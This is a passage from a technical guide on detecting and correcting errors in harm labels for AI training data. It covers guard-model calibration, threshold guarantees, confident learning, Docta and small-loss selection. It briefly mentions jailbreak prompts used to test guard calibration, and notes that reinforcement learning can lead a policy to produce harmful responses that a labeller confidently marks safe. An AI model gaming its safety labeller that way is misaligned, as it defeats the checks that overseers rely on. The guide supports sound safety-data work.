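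Most of the effort in building an error predictor is checking labels by hand. The audit of the running example covered 900 labels and found 81 errors, which is enough data to fit a few weights but not to train a large network. The predictor may also learn only the kinds of mistake in the clean set and miss new ones. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on question answering that tried to reduce this risk by training an error predictor on examples from both familiar and unfamiliar domains.

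### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be useful if it is calibrated, so that 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are correct, or if it ranks correct labels above wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first. To calculate it, a team sorts the labels into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

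$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose the labeller's average confidence in the running example is 99.9% in the high group, 99% in the middle and 98% in the low one. The real accuracies are 98%, 80% and 62%. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.019 + 0.15 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.36, or 6.2%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. If we treat labels in the same group as tied, the running example has an AUROC of 0.81.

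These badly inflated confidences still rank the groups correctly. Replacing them with the groups' accuracies of 98%, 80% and 62% would bring the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.81. If the labeller instead gave every label a confidence of 93.5%, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero and the AUROC 0.5, so the confidences would be perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering.

The curve of error against coverage shows what ranking is worth in practice. Coverage is the share of labels that the team keeps. In the running example, keeping the top 80% gives an error rate of 2%, keeping 95% gives 4.8% and keeping everything gives 6.5%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) summarises the whole curve by the area under it. With the labels in order of falling confidence and $e_{(i)} = 1$ if the $i$-th is wrong, the error at coverage $k/N$ is

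$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)},$$

and the area is the average of $R_k$ over all $k$. Lower is better.

Badshah and colleagues compared several estimators on the same judge, Llama-3.1-70B, using general preferences from a benchmark called RewardBench.

| Source of confidence in *SCOPE* | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token | 86.6% | 0.092 | 0.752 |
| Number stated in words | 86.6% | 0.059 | 0.485 |
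| Agreement between the two orders | 88.0% | 0.082 | 0.726 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 88.0% | 0.062 | 0.761 |

The stated confidence has the lowest ECE but ranks the verdicts no better than chance, so a team that chose its estimator by ECE alone would pick one that is useless for filtering. It makes more sense to choose by AUROC or the error–coverage curve and correct the calibration afterwards.

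Jung and colleagues found that simulated annotators improved both measures. For GPT-4-turbo on one set of preferences, the ECE fell from 0.217 with the token probability to 0.095 with simulated annotators, and the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72. But in a full filtering system, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost. Extra annotators may help more on another dataset, but a team should test two or three before paying for five.

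### How well guard models know when they are wrong

The main early test of confidence on harm labels is a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which examined nine guard models across 12 benchmarks, some for classifying prompts and some for classifying responses. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). For several of the guards, most confidences lay between 90% and 100%, well above the accuracy of those verdicts. ECE also varied widely by benchmark, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4% to 33.8% on prompts.

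The study tested whether jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, affect calibration. The guards were generally worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts than on the responses to them. WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on the prompts despite an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful). Overconfidence alone cannot explain that ECE, because it cannot add more than the error rate, which is at most 13.4% if the F1 score refers to harmful prompts, as it usually does. WildGuard must also have been underconfident about many verdicts that it got right.

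Responses matter more for harm labels, and calibration on responses varied with the model that wrote them. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala, an older chatbot. Some of these sets were small, which makes ECE less reliable, but the differences are large enough to suggest that a team should not rely on a calibration figure measured on another model's responses.

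Lek and colleagues repeated the exercise in September 2026 with 13 guards, including newer ones and their own, LLaDA-Guard. The average ECE ranged from 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small Granite Guardian model. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking harmful texts above safe ones, but its ECE was 13.8%, worse than seven of the others. It also made more high-confidence mistakes than LLaDA-Guard. The problem that Liu and colleagues described therefore persists in newer guards.

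ECE also depends on how researchers choose the texts. On data from the Safe RLHF project, WildGuard's ECE was 23.3% in the 2024 study and 6.0% in the 2026 one. The later study kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, which may explain much of the difference. Errors in the benchmark's labels can also make a guard look overconfident. If a guard is right 99% of the time and 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy will be about 94%.

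Confident labels can still be wrong when the average expected calibration error (ECE) is low. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that detect malicious instructions in prompts, cites the argument that ECE does not limit the damage from errors because it ignores where in the range of scores they occur. A guard that is slightly overconfident about every response can have the same ECE as one that is certain but wrong about a small group of dangerous responses.

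### Correcting the confidence

Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence with a single number, $T$. A team does it in three steps.

1. Run the labeller on the clean set and record the two verdict logits for each text.
2. Divide both logits by $T$, recalculate the probabilities and find the $T$ that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the labeller gave to the correct class.
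3. Divide the logits of all other texts by the same $T$.

If $T$ is 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and one of 99.9% becomes 97%. The verdicts and their order by confidence do not change, so the AUROC stays the same. If a team has oversampled some kinds of text in its clean set, it has to weight the examples to correct for this when it fits $T$.

A single temperature cannot help if the labeller is overconfident about medicine but roughly well calibrated on other topics. It works best when the labeller is similarly overconfident on every topic. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the vision-language guard that gave labels without reasoning was close to this case, and a single temperature cut its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to others. When the guards classified responses, this lowered the average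 ECE of eight of the nine, usually by a few percentage points. It raised the average ECE of MD-Judge, which was the best calibrated to begin with, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Contextual calibration needs no clean set. It tries to remove a labeller's general leaning towards one verdict:

1. Give the labeller an input with no content, such as a space or "N/A", and record its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe".
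2. For each real text, divide the probability of each verdict by the probability recorded for it in the first step.
3. Rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.

The correction can be large enough to flip a label. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8% when both the prompt and the response were replaced with a space. Suppose it gives a real response a 10% probability of harm. Dividing 0.10 by 0.012 gives 8.33, and dividing 0.90 by 0.988 gives 0.91. Normalizing these gives a corrected probability of harm of 90%.

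An empty response really is safe, so the 98.8% is partly a correct judgement, but contextual calibration treats all of it as bias. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the method lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards on prompts but raised it for seven of nine on responses. MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. For harm labels on responses, temperature scaling is the safer first choice, and a team should check either method on labels that it did not use for fitting.

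### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Good average calibration does not show how many errors will remain above a chosen confidence threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* points out that the risk at a threshold chosen from a limited sample is a separate statistical question. On the MT-Bench benchmark, Badshah and colleagues set a target of 10% errors and chose thresholds as though the confidences were accurate, but the real error rates were between 18% and 25%.

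Jung and colleagues' method sets the threshold on a clean set instead. The team chooses the highest error rate it will accept, $\alpha$, and a small probability of failure, $\delta$. It then starts with a very high threshold, so that it keeps only the most confident labels, and counts how many of the $n$ it keeps are wrong. If $w$ are wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate is the largest $R$ for which

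$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, R) \le w\big) \ge \delta.$$

This bound is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely. If the bound is no higher than $\alpha$, the team lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the test. The team stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

Fixing the order in advance limits the risk that the team picks a threshold that passed only by chance. The procedure can accept a threshold that is too low only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

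Suppose the team in the running example sets both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 5%, checks 1,000 randomly drawn labels and finds errors in the expected proportions. Of the 800 high-confidence labels, 16 are wrong, which gives an upper bound of 3.0%, so the group passes. Adding the middle group brings the total to 46 errors in 950 labels, an observed error rate of 4.8%. The upper bound is just over 6%, so the team can guarantee only the high-confidence group. With a smaller clean set, it might not be able to guarantee even that group. For example, 2 errors among 100 high-confidence labels give a bound of 6.2%.

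A team that relied on the observed rate of 4.8% would have kept both groups. This would have been fine in the invented data, where the true rate is also 4.8%, but relying on the observed rate often fails in practice. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement with human preferences and split their data at random 1,000 times. Thresholds based on GPT-4's observed error met the target in 54% of the splits. The method Jung and colleagues propose, with $\delta$ at 10%, met it in 91%, as the theory predicts.

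*SCOPE*, by Badshah and colleagues, offers a weaker guarantee in exchange for higher coverage. It accepts a threshold if the number of errors minus $\alpha$ times the number of labels kept is at most −1. For the high and middle groups together, this is 46 − 0.05 × 950 = −1.5, so it would keep 9,500 labels, while the stricter test keeps 8,000. *SCOPE* guarantees an error rate of at most 5% on average over many possible clean sets, whereas Jung and colleagues limit the probability that a team's own clean set leads it to exceed the target. The stricter guarantee seems more useful for a single dataset that will train a reward model.

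Both methods were built for pairs, but *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper by the same team, applies the binomial bound to single true-or-false verdicts, which are closer to harm labels. If the judge's confidence in its verdict on a factual answer is too low, it searches the web and judges again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. The proof covers any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many threshold pairs for the one that keeps the most verdicts. The paper therefore also reports a cautious version that divides $\delta$ by the number of threshold pairs. A team that adds a second check for doubtful harm labels would need the same correction.

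The guarantee applies to the kept labels as a whole, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of label. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 high-confidence labels are "safe" labels on medical responses, and 100 of them are wrong. The error rate is then 25% for these labels and 0.8% for the other 7,600, although the overall rate is still 2%. If harmful medical responses labeled "safe" are the main concern, the team needs a separate threshold for medical "safe" labels and enough checked medical labels to set it.

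### Why the guarantee lapses when the responses change

The binomial calculation treats the clean set as a random sample of the labels the team will apply the threshold to. Once training changes the policy, new responses come from a different distribution. Suppose the policy starts to give more medical advice, and medical "safe" labels grow from 5% to 20% of the high-confidence group. If the error rates stay at 25% for medical labels and 0.8% for the rest, the group's error rate rises from 2% to 5.6%. This exceeds the 5% limit, even though the labeller is no less accurate on either kind of response.

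The guarantee can still hold under a milder change. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on responses from another. The judges reached the target in more than 90% of the runs, with slightly lower coverage. But nobody had trained those chatbots to satisfy the judges, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce harmful responses that the labeller labels safe with high confidence. To renew the guarantee, the team has to check a fresh random sample of the current policy's responses and set the threshold again.

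## Finding mislabelled examples across a dataset

Comparing similar examples across a dataset can sometimes reveal mistakes that a labeller's confidence would not, because the labeller was sure of the wrong label. Suppose nineteen responses explain how to dilute bleach for cleaning a floor and are all labelled "safe", while a twentieth gives nearly the same instructions and is labelled "harmful". The twentieth label is probably wrong, even if the labeller was confident in it.

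Several methods can look for mislabelled examples across a whole dataset without new human checks. Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on the other labels. Nearest-neighbour consensus compares each label with those of the most similar texts, and small-loss selection measures how easily a model learns each label.

### Confident learning

Cleanlab, the program that Pan and colleagues ran on five preference datasets, uses confident learning. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for comparing error-detection methods, describes the central step of confident learning as estimating how often each observed label occurs with each true class.

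1. Split the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and use it to predict the probability of harm for each response in the fifth. Repeat until every response has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "harmful" is the average predicted probability of harm among responses with a "harmful" label, and the threshold for "safe" is the average predicted probability of safety among responses with a "safe" label.
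3. For each response, find the class whose probability reaches its threshold, and add one to the count for that combination of label and class. If both classes reach their thresholds, use the more probable one. If neither does, leave the response out.
4. Scale up the counts for each label so that they add up to the number of responses with that label. The confident disagreements now give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
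5. Flag the responses that step 3 counted as disagreements. (Another version flags the estimated number of errors for each label, starting with the labels that the classifier finds least probable.)

Here is a small invented case. The last column is for small-loss selection, which uses the same eight responses below.

| Response | Label | Predicted probability of harm | Loss on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
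| A | Safe | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | Safe | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| C | Safe | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| D | Safe | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| E | Harmful | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| F | Harmful | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| G | Harmful | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| H | Harmful | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The threshold for "safe" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.15, which is 0.70. The threshold for "harmful" is 0.60. Response D has a "safe" label but a 0.85 probability of being harmful, and H has a "harmful" label but a 0.90 probability of being safe, so both count as disagreements. G reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted. There is therefore one disagreement among four "safe" labels and one among three "harmful" labels. Scaling these counts to all eight labels gives an estimate of 1 wrong "safe" label and 1.33 wrong "harmful" ones, or 29% of the total. The method flags D and H.

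The class thresholds make confident learning more conservative than flagging every label that differs from the classifier's prediction. If the classifier gave a ninth response labelled "safe" a 0.55 probability of harm, its prediction would differ from the label, but confident learning would not flag the response because 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.60.

If the classifier had trained on D, it might have memorised the "safe" label, and the disagreement would have disappeared.

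### Nearest-neighbour consensus

If two similar texts have the same true label, any disagreement between their observed labels means that one of the labels is wrong. The rate of disagreement therefore shows how noisy the labels are. Suppose the noise is symmetric, so that the labeller makes errors at the same rate $e$ on harmful and safe texts, and that it errs independently on the two neighbours. Their labels agree if both are right or both are wrong:

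$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e).$$

If neighbours agree 82% of the time, then $2e(1-e) = 0.18$, which gives an error rate of 10%. (A rate of 90% fits equally well, but we can usually rule that out.)

With separate miss and false-alarm rates there are three unknowns, because the share of harmful texts is also unknown, so we need three observations. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, get them by comparing each text with its two nearest neighbours. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful texts, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probabilities that one text, two neighbours and three neighbours all have "harmful" labels are

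$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= (1-h)f + h(1-m),\\ c_2 &= (1-h)f^2 + h(1-m)^2,\\ c_3 &= (1-h)f^3 + h(1-m)^3. \end{aligned}$$

If the running example had the same rates but purely class-dependent noise, a team would observe $c_1 = 0.305$, $c_2 = 0.2448$ and $c_3 = 0.2188$. Two sets of rates fit these numbers. The true set has $h = 0.30$, $m = 0.10$ and $f = 0.05$. The other swaps the two classes and has $m = 0.95$ and $f = 0.90$, but the team can reject it because $m$ and $f$ add up to more than 1. The team can therefore recover the whole transition matrix without checking any labels.

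Zhu and colleagues built this method into a program called Docta, which works in five steps.

1. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and find its two nearest neighbours.
2. Count how often each label occurs, how often each pair of labels occurs on a text and its nearest neighbour, and how often each combination occurs on all three texts.
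3. Search for the transition matrix and the true class shares that come closest to reproducing these frequencies.
4. Score each label by the support it has among the text's $k$ nearest neighbours, and rank the texts within each label.
5. Estimate from the transition matrix how many labels of each kind are wrong, and flag that many from the bottom of each ranking.

The score in step 4 is the cosine similarity between the neighbours' labels and the text's own label. If eight of ten neighbours are labelled "safe" and two "harmful", their label vector is (0.8, 0.2). A "safe" label on the text then scores $0.8/\sqrt{0.8^2+0.2^2} = 0.97$, and a "harmful" label scores 0.24.

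Step 5 uses Bayes' rule. In the running example, the probability that a "harmful" label is correct is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{labelled harmful}) = \frac{(1-m)\,h}{c_1} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.305} = 0.885.$$

Docta would therefore flag the lowest-scoring 350 of the 3,050 "harmful" labels (11.5%) and, by the same calculation, the lowest-scoring 300 of the 6,950 "safe" labels. These counts would equal the numbers of wrong labels, but the flagged labels would all be wrong only if every wrong label in each class scored below every correct one.

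The estimate also depends on the two assumptions about neighbours. If 5% of neighbouring texts really have different true labels, a symmetric error rate of 10% will be estimated as 12%. This could easily happen with texts that differ by one crucial word. If the labeller instead makes the same mistake on both neighbours, their labels will agree and the estimate will be too low.

### Small-loss selection

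Neural networks tend to learn the patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. Early in training, a wrong label therefore tends to have a high loss, because it contradicts what the model has learned from the other examples. Small-loss selection treats such labels as suspect:

1. Train the model on all the labels for a short time.
2. Calculate the loss $-\ln p$ for each example, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed label.
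3. Keep a fixed share of the examples, starting with the lowest losses, and flag or drop the rest.
4. Continue training on the examples that remain, and repeat the selection as the model improves.

Suppose that after one pass through the data, a model gives the eight responses in the table above the same probabilities as before. The team estimates that 25% of the labels are wrong, so it keeps the six responses with the lowest losses and drops D and H. If the team had trained the model for much longer before filtering, the model might have memorised the "safe" label on D. It might then have given D a 0.05 probability of harm instead of 0.85, and D's loss would have been as low as A's.

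Because a single measurement depends heavily on timing, a variant called the area under the margin (AUM) averages the margin over the whole of training. The margin at each checkpoint is the observed label's score minus the highest score of any other class. If D's margins at four checkpoints are −0.70, −0.50, 0.10 and 0.90, their average is −0.05. A, which the model learns at once, might have margins of 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.96, which average 0.79. D still looks suspicious on average, even though the model has learned both labels by the end.

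Small-loss selection has another weakness, which is that the model chooses its own training data. If it wrongly decides that a correct label is suspect, it stops training on that label and has no chance to change its mind. Co-teaching reduces this risk by training two networks that select examples for each other:

1. Start two networks with different random weights and give both the same batch of examples.
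2. Have each network pick the examples on which it has the lowest loss.
3. Update each network on the examples that the other one picked.
4. Repeat with the next batch. Keep almost everything at first, then gradually reduce the share to one minus the estimated error rate.

Suppose the first network would drop D and H, while the second would drop D and G. Each network trains on the examples the other keeps, so the first trains on everything except D and G, and the second on everything except D and H. G is correctly labelled but hard for the second network to fit, and the exchange keeps it in that network's training data. However, H is mislabelled, and the exchange puts it back into the first network's training data. The exchange helps only while the networks make different mistakes, and they become more alike during training.

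Pan and colleagues tried two of these methods on PKU-SafeRLHF after deliberately flipping some of the training labels. Ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 0.089 on the untouched test labels. Co-teaching reduced it to 0.082, and a transition matrix estimated from neighbours reduced it to 0.079. Both gains are modest, and the flipped labels may have been easier to spot than a real labeller's mistakes.

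All of these methods can fail on the medical advice in the running example, where the labeller marked 140 of 200 harmful responses "safe". Because most of the labels are wrong, a classifier will predict the wrong label, the nearest neighbours will mostly share it, and the loss on the wrong labels will be low. The 60 correct "harmful" labels will look suspicious instead, so a team that dropped or flipped them would make the medical data worse. These methods work best on scattered errors, and a team still needs the human audit to find clustered ones.

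### Calibrating the detector

Confident learning and small-loss selection both depend on a model's probabilities, which can be unreliable for rare classes. Suppose harmful responses are rare, and the model gives a group of obviously harmful ones only a 0.3 probability of being harmful. A correct "harmful" label on one of these responses would then look more suspicious than an incorrect "safe" label, because the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" a probability of 0.7.

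If 80% of the responses that score 0.3 are harmful, calibration replaces the 0.3 with 0.8, which makes "harmful" the more likely label instead of "safe". Temperature scaling cannot do this for a single model with two classes, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it fits $\sigma(as + b)$ to the model's output $s$, and the constant $b$ can shift every response towards "harmful". Isotonic regression can too, because it fits a non-decreasing step function that maps each predicted probability to the observed frequency.

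Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested whether this helps. They used 19 text and tabular datasets whose labels came from crude rules, such as marking a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Four detectors ranked the labels: AUM, small loss, a score from Cleanlab, and the share of several classifiers that predicted the observed label. For each detector, the researchers removed the most suspicious examples, trained a final classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data.

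Calibrating the detector's model first lowered the final loss on 12 to 16 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detector and the calibration method, and these improvements were all statistically significant across the datasets. The gains varied widely. On Amazon reviews, training on all the labels gave a loss of 0.63, and removing exactly the wrong ones gave 0.33. Filtering with Cleanlab's score gave 0.59 without calibration and 0.35 with isotonic regression. On a dataset about tennis, no method made a difference.

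Calibration also stopped the detectors from removing too many examples of rare classes. In a set of text messages of which 90% were legitimate, the five labels that uncalibrated AUM ranked most suspicious were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had marked legitimate. Harm labels have the same problem once safety training makes harmful responses rare, because a detector that flags every rare label would remove many correct "harmful" labels.

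Calibration began to help with a few dozen clean labels and gained little from more than about 100, so the 900 audit labels in the running example would be plenty. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, calibration was about as likely to worsen the results as to improve them.

None of the 19 datasets was about harmful responses, and the models were all linear classifiers, far simpler than a modern reward model. Chibane and colleagues judged the detectors only by how well the final classifier performed, not by how many of the flagged labels were wrong. Calibration is still worth trying because it takes little work.

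### What Docta found in harm datasets

The most extensive attempt to find errors in harm labels is the Docta study, released in 2023 and revised in 2024. Zhu and colleagues wanted a cheaper alternative to repeated human labelling. They estimated that collecting ten human judgements on each of seven labels for about two million online comments had cost about two million dollars.

The Docta study used 11 datasets built from five sources. Seven came from Jigsaw's Civil Comments, one for each type of abuse, such as insults or threats. The others were PKU-SafeRLHF, the similar BeaverTails, and two from Anthropic: Harmless, which contains pairs of conversations, and Red-Team, which contains attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour. For every dataset, Docta used the same ready-made embedding model to find each example's neighbours, then replaced the labels it flagged. It changed 6.16%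 of the labels on average, ranging from 2.22% for obscenity to 15.11% for Harmless.

These shares are much lower than the error rates Docta had estimated. For PKU-SafeRLHF, it estimated error rates of 12.5% for one class and 10.7% for the other, which implies that at least 10.7% of all labels were wrong, but it changed only 4.46%. Zhu and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative, and the error rates they estimated afterward were still 7.8% and 6.5%.

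The matrix for Harmless was

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.502 & 0.498 \\ 0.502 & 0.498 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two rows are the same, which would mean that the labels carry no information about harm. They match because Zhu and colleagues treated "safer" as "safe". They split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation 0 and the other 1, even when both were harmful. Paired conversations also usually differ only in the last response, so a conversation's nearest neighbour may often have been its own partner, which always had the opposite label.

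When Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs whole and asked only which conversation was more harmful, Docta flagged 5.4% of them. Most of the apparent noise in the split data therefore came from the conversion, not the annotators.

To see whether cleaning helped, the study trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, as classifiers on the original labels and on the cleaned ones. The first test scored each classifier against the same kind of labels it was trained on, original or cleaned. The second used only examples whose labels Docta had left unchanged. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the four conversation datasets.

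| Dataset | Labels changed | Same kind of labels: original → cleaned | Unchanged labels only: original → cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 88.4% → 92.1% | 91.6% → 92.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 86.0% → 91.4% | 90.2% → 91.3% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 49.7% → 68.8% | 48.0% → 63.2% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 79.3% → 82.1% | 82.1% → 82.9% |

The first comparison favours the cleaned labels. Docta makes labels agree with those of similar texts, which makes them easier to predict whether or not they are right. A program that changed every label to "safe" would let a classifier score 100%. The second comparison is fairer because both classifiers are tested on the same labels, and the gains there mostly shrink to about a point or less. GPT-2's results show the same pattern. But the second comparison still leaves out every example on which Docta disagreed with the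 original label, which are the examples needed to show whether Docta was right.

Harmless is the exception, with a gain of 15 points even on unchanged labels. The classifier trained on the original split labels did no better than guessing, so almost any removal of contradictions would have helped. Training on whole pairs worked better even before the labels were cleaned. Llama 2, a larger model, reached 70.2% on the unchanged pairs with the original labels and 72.2% with the cleaned ones.

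The study used F1 scores on the Civil Comments datasets because abusive comments were rare. BERT's score for severe toxicity rose from 8 to 46 in the first test and from 8 to 27 in the second. For obscenity, it fell from 53 to 51 in the first test and rose by one point in the second.

### Why Docta and Cleanlab disagree

Cleanlab, as Pan and colleagues ran it, gives very different figures for data from the same sources.

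| Source | Program | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Docta | One response | 4.46% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab | One of 118,251 samples | 1.44% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Docta | One conversation from a split pair | 15.11% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Docta | A whole pair | 5.4% |
| HH-RLHF, which includes Harmless | Cleanlab | One of 321,600 samples | 38.97% |

The two studies differ first in their data. Zhu and colleagues used an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF with more than 300,000 entries, while Pan and colleagues used a later one with 118,251 samples, labelled by people and language models together. For Anthropic's data, Zhu and colleagues ran Docta on only the 42,000 or so pairs about harmlessness. The full HH-RLHF dataset also includes pairs about helpfulness, and its training set has 160,800 pairs. That is exactly half of the 321,600 samples that Pan and colleagues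 checked with Cleanlab, so they probably split the pairs as well.

The programs may also have checked different labels. Docta checked whether PKU-SafeRLHF's safe-or-unsafe labels were right. In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues used the dataset's severity levels (0 to 3), which they split into two classes at the mean. If they ran Cleanlab on those two classes, its 1.44% figure is weak evidence about errors in the safety labels.

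The methods also differ in how they handle labels that cannot be predicted from the response alone. If responses are labelled "preferred" only because their partners were worse, a classifier that scores one response at a time lacks the information to predict the label and will give probabilities close to 0.5. The class thresholds in confident learning will then also be close to 0.5, and nearly half of the responses will fall on the wrong side by a small margin. Confident learning will count these as confident disagreements, even though the classifier is not confident. This could account for much of the 38.97% for HH-RLHF, and for the even higher figure that Cleanlab gave for SHP. Docta also estimated that about half of the split Harmless labels were wrong, but it changed only 15.11% of them.

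A team therefore cannot use either program's figure as a dataset's error rate. For PKU-SafeRLHF alone, the estimates range from 1.44% to about 12%.

### How many flags are real errors

Zhu and colleagues had their own annotators check 2,000 of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments. Docta had flagged half of these, and the other half were a random sample of the labels it had not flagged. The annotators found 415 errors among the flagged labels and 189 among the others. The study reports that Docta caught 415 of 604 errors, or 69%.

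That figure applies only to the sample, in which half of the labels were flagged. In the full dataset, Docta flagged 4.82% of labels. For every 100,000 labels, we would expect about 2,000 errors among the 4,820 flagged labels and 18,000 among the other 95,180. By this estimate, Docta finds only about 10% of the errors.

The annotators judged that 585 of the 1,000 flagged labels were already correct. Docta's automatic correction would have made all of these wrong while fixing the other 415, so by this check the cleaned labels were worse than the originals. The annotators agreed with 73 of the 97 changes from "toxic" to "non-toxic", but with only 342 of the 903 changes from "non-toxic" to "toxic".

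A second check was far more favourable to Docta. One annotator labelled 200 examples from each of three datasets, and the accuracy of the toxicity labels rose from 91.0% before cleaning to 95.3% after. To achieve that by changing 4.82% of the labels, Docta would have to be right about 94% of the time, compared with 41.5% in the larger check. The larger check is better evidence. A sample of 200 contains only about ten changed labels, so the 94% figure is very uncertain, and the annotator had explanations from ChatGPT that may have influenced the verdicts.

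Classifiers trained on the cleaned labels still did better when tested against human labels. On the 2,000 checked comments, BERT's F1 score rose from 47 to 54 and GPT-2's from 41 to 55. But F1 doesn't count the harmless comments that a classifier correctly labels harmless. Among the 1,000 flagged comments, the original labels match the annotators 58.5% of the time but have an F1 score of only 10, because they miss nearly all the toxic ones. The cleaned labels match 41.5% of the time but have an F1 score of 54. The classifiers may therefore have scored higher by catching more toxic comments while also wrongly flagging many more harmless ones.

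Some of the disagreement may come from how Zhu and colleagues assigned labels rather than from errors. They marked a comment "toxic" if at least 30% of its original raters had called it toxic, so a reviewer who calls such a comment harmless may agree with most of the raters. In Red-Team, they gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange, a user asks for help with an unspecified plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help. The exchange was labelled "harmful" because of the conversation it came from, and Docta sensibly changed the label.

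Docta also made changes that look like mistakes. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one response blames preservatives in vaccines for autism at some length, then ends by saying that there is no proof of a causal link. Docta changed its label from "unsafe" to "safe", and Zhu and colleagues list it among the errors that Docta found.

Flags are still useful for deciding which labels people should check first. In the sample of 2,000, reviewers checked about 2.4 flagged labels per error found, compared with 5.3 unflagged ones, so using the flags would cut the work by more than half. Zhu and colleagues estimate a saving of about 90% for finding toxic comments labelled "non-toxic", but they assume that such comments make up only 3% of the dataset. If errors are as common as their sample of unflagged labels suggests, a random search would also find them fairly quickly, and the flags would save much less.

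## Using noisy-label methods from image classification on text

Researchers developed most methods for finding label errors using images. Goswami and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on these methods for *AQuA* and found that fewer than 15 had used text. A typical test set is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The same methods are easy to run on harm labels because they need only embeddings or losses. Whether they work depends on how far harm labels meet four assumptions: near neighbours share a class, some examples unmistakably belong to their class, a model learns the correct labels first, and errors are unrelated to content.

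### Near neighbours with opposite labels

Two photographs with similar embeddings usually show the same kind of object, but changing one word in a text can reverse its meaning. In this invented example, all six labels are correct. A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about adding ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding.

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| **"Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin."** | **Harmful** |
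| Neighbour 1: "No, you can't take ibuprofen with warfarin." | Safe |
| Neighbour 2: "You shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin." | Safe |
| Neighbour 3: "Don't take ibuprofen while you're on warfarin." | Safe |
| Neighbour 4: "Ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen with warfarin." | Safe |
| Neighbour 5: "Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin." | Harmful |

Four of the five neighbours are labelled "safe". Under Docta's scoring, the correct "harmful" label gets 0.24 and a "safe" label would get 0.97, so a program that corrects labels automatically could change the label to "safe".

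This failure depends on the embedding. If the embedding model mainly captures the topic, all six responses will be close together. If it also separates permission from warning, the two "yes" answers may form their own group, and the vote will then be correct.

### Unmistakable examples

Some methods estimate error rates from anchor points, which are examples that almost certainly belong to one class. If a text $x$ is certainly harmful, any "safe" label on it is a miss, so

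$$P(\text{labelled safe} \mid x) = m,$$

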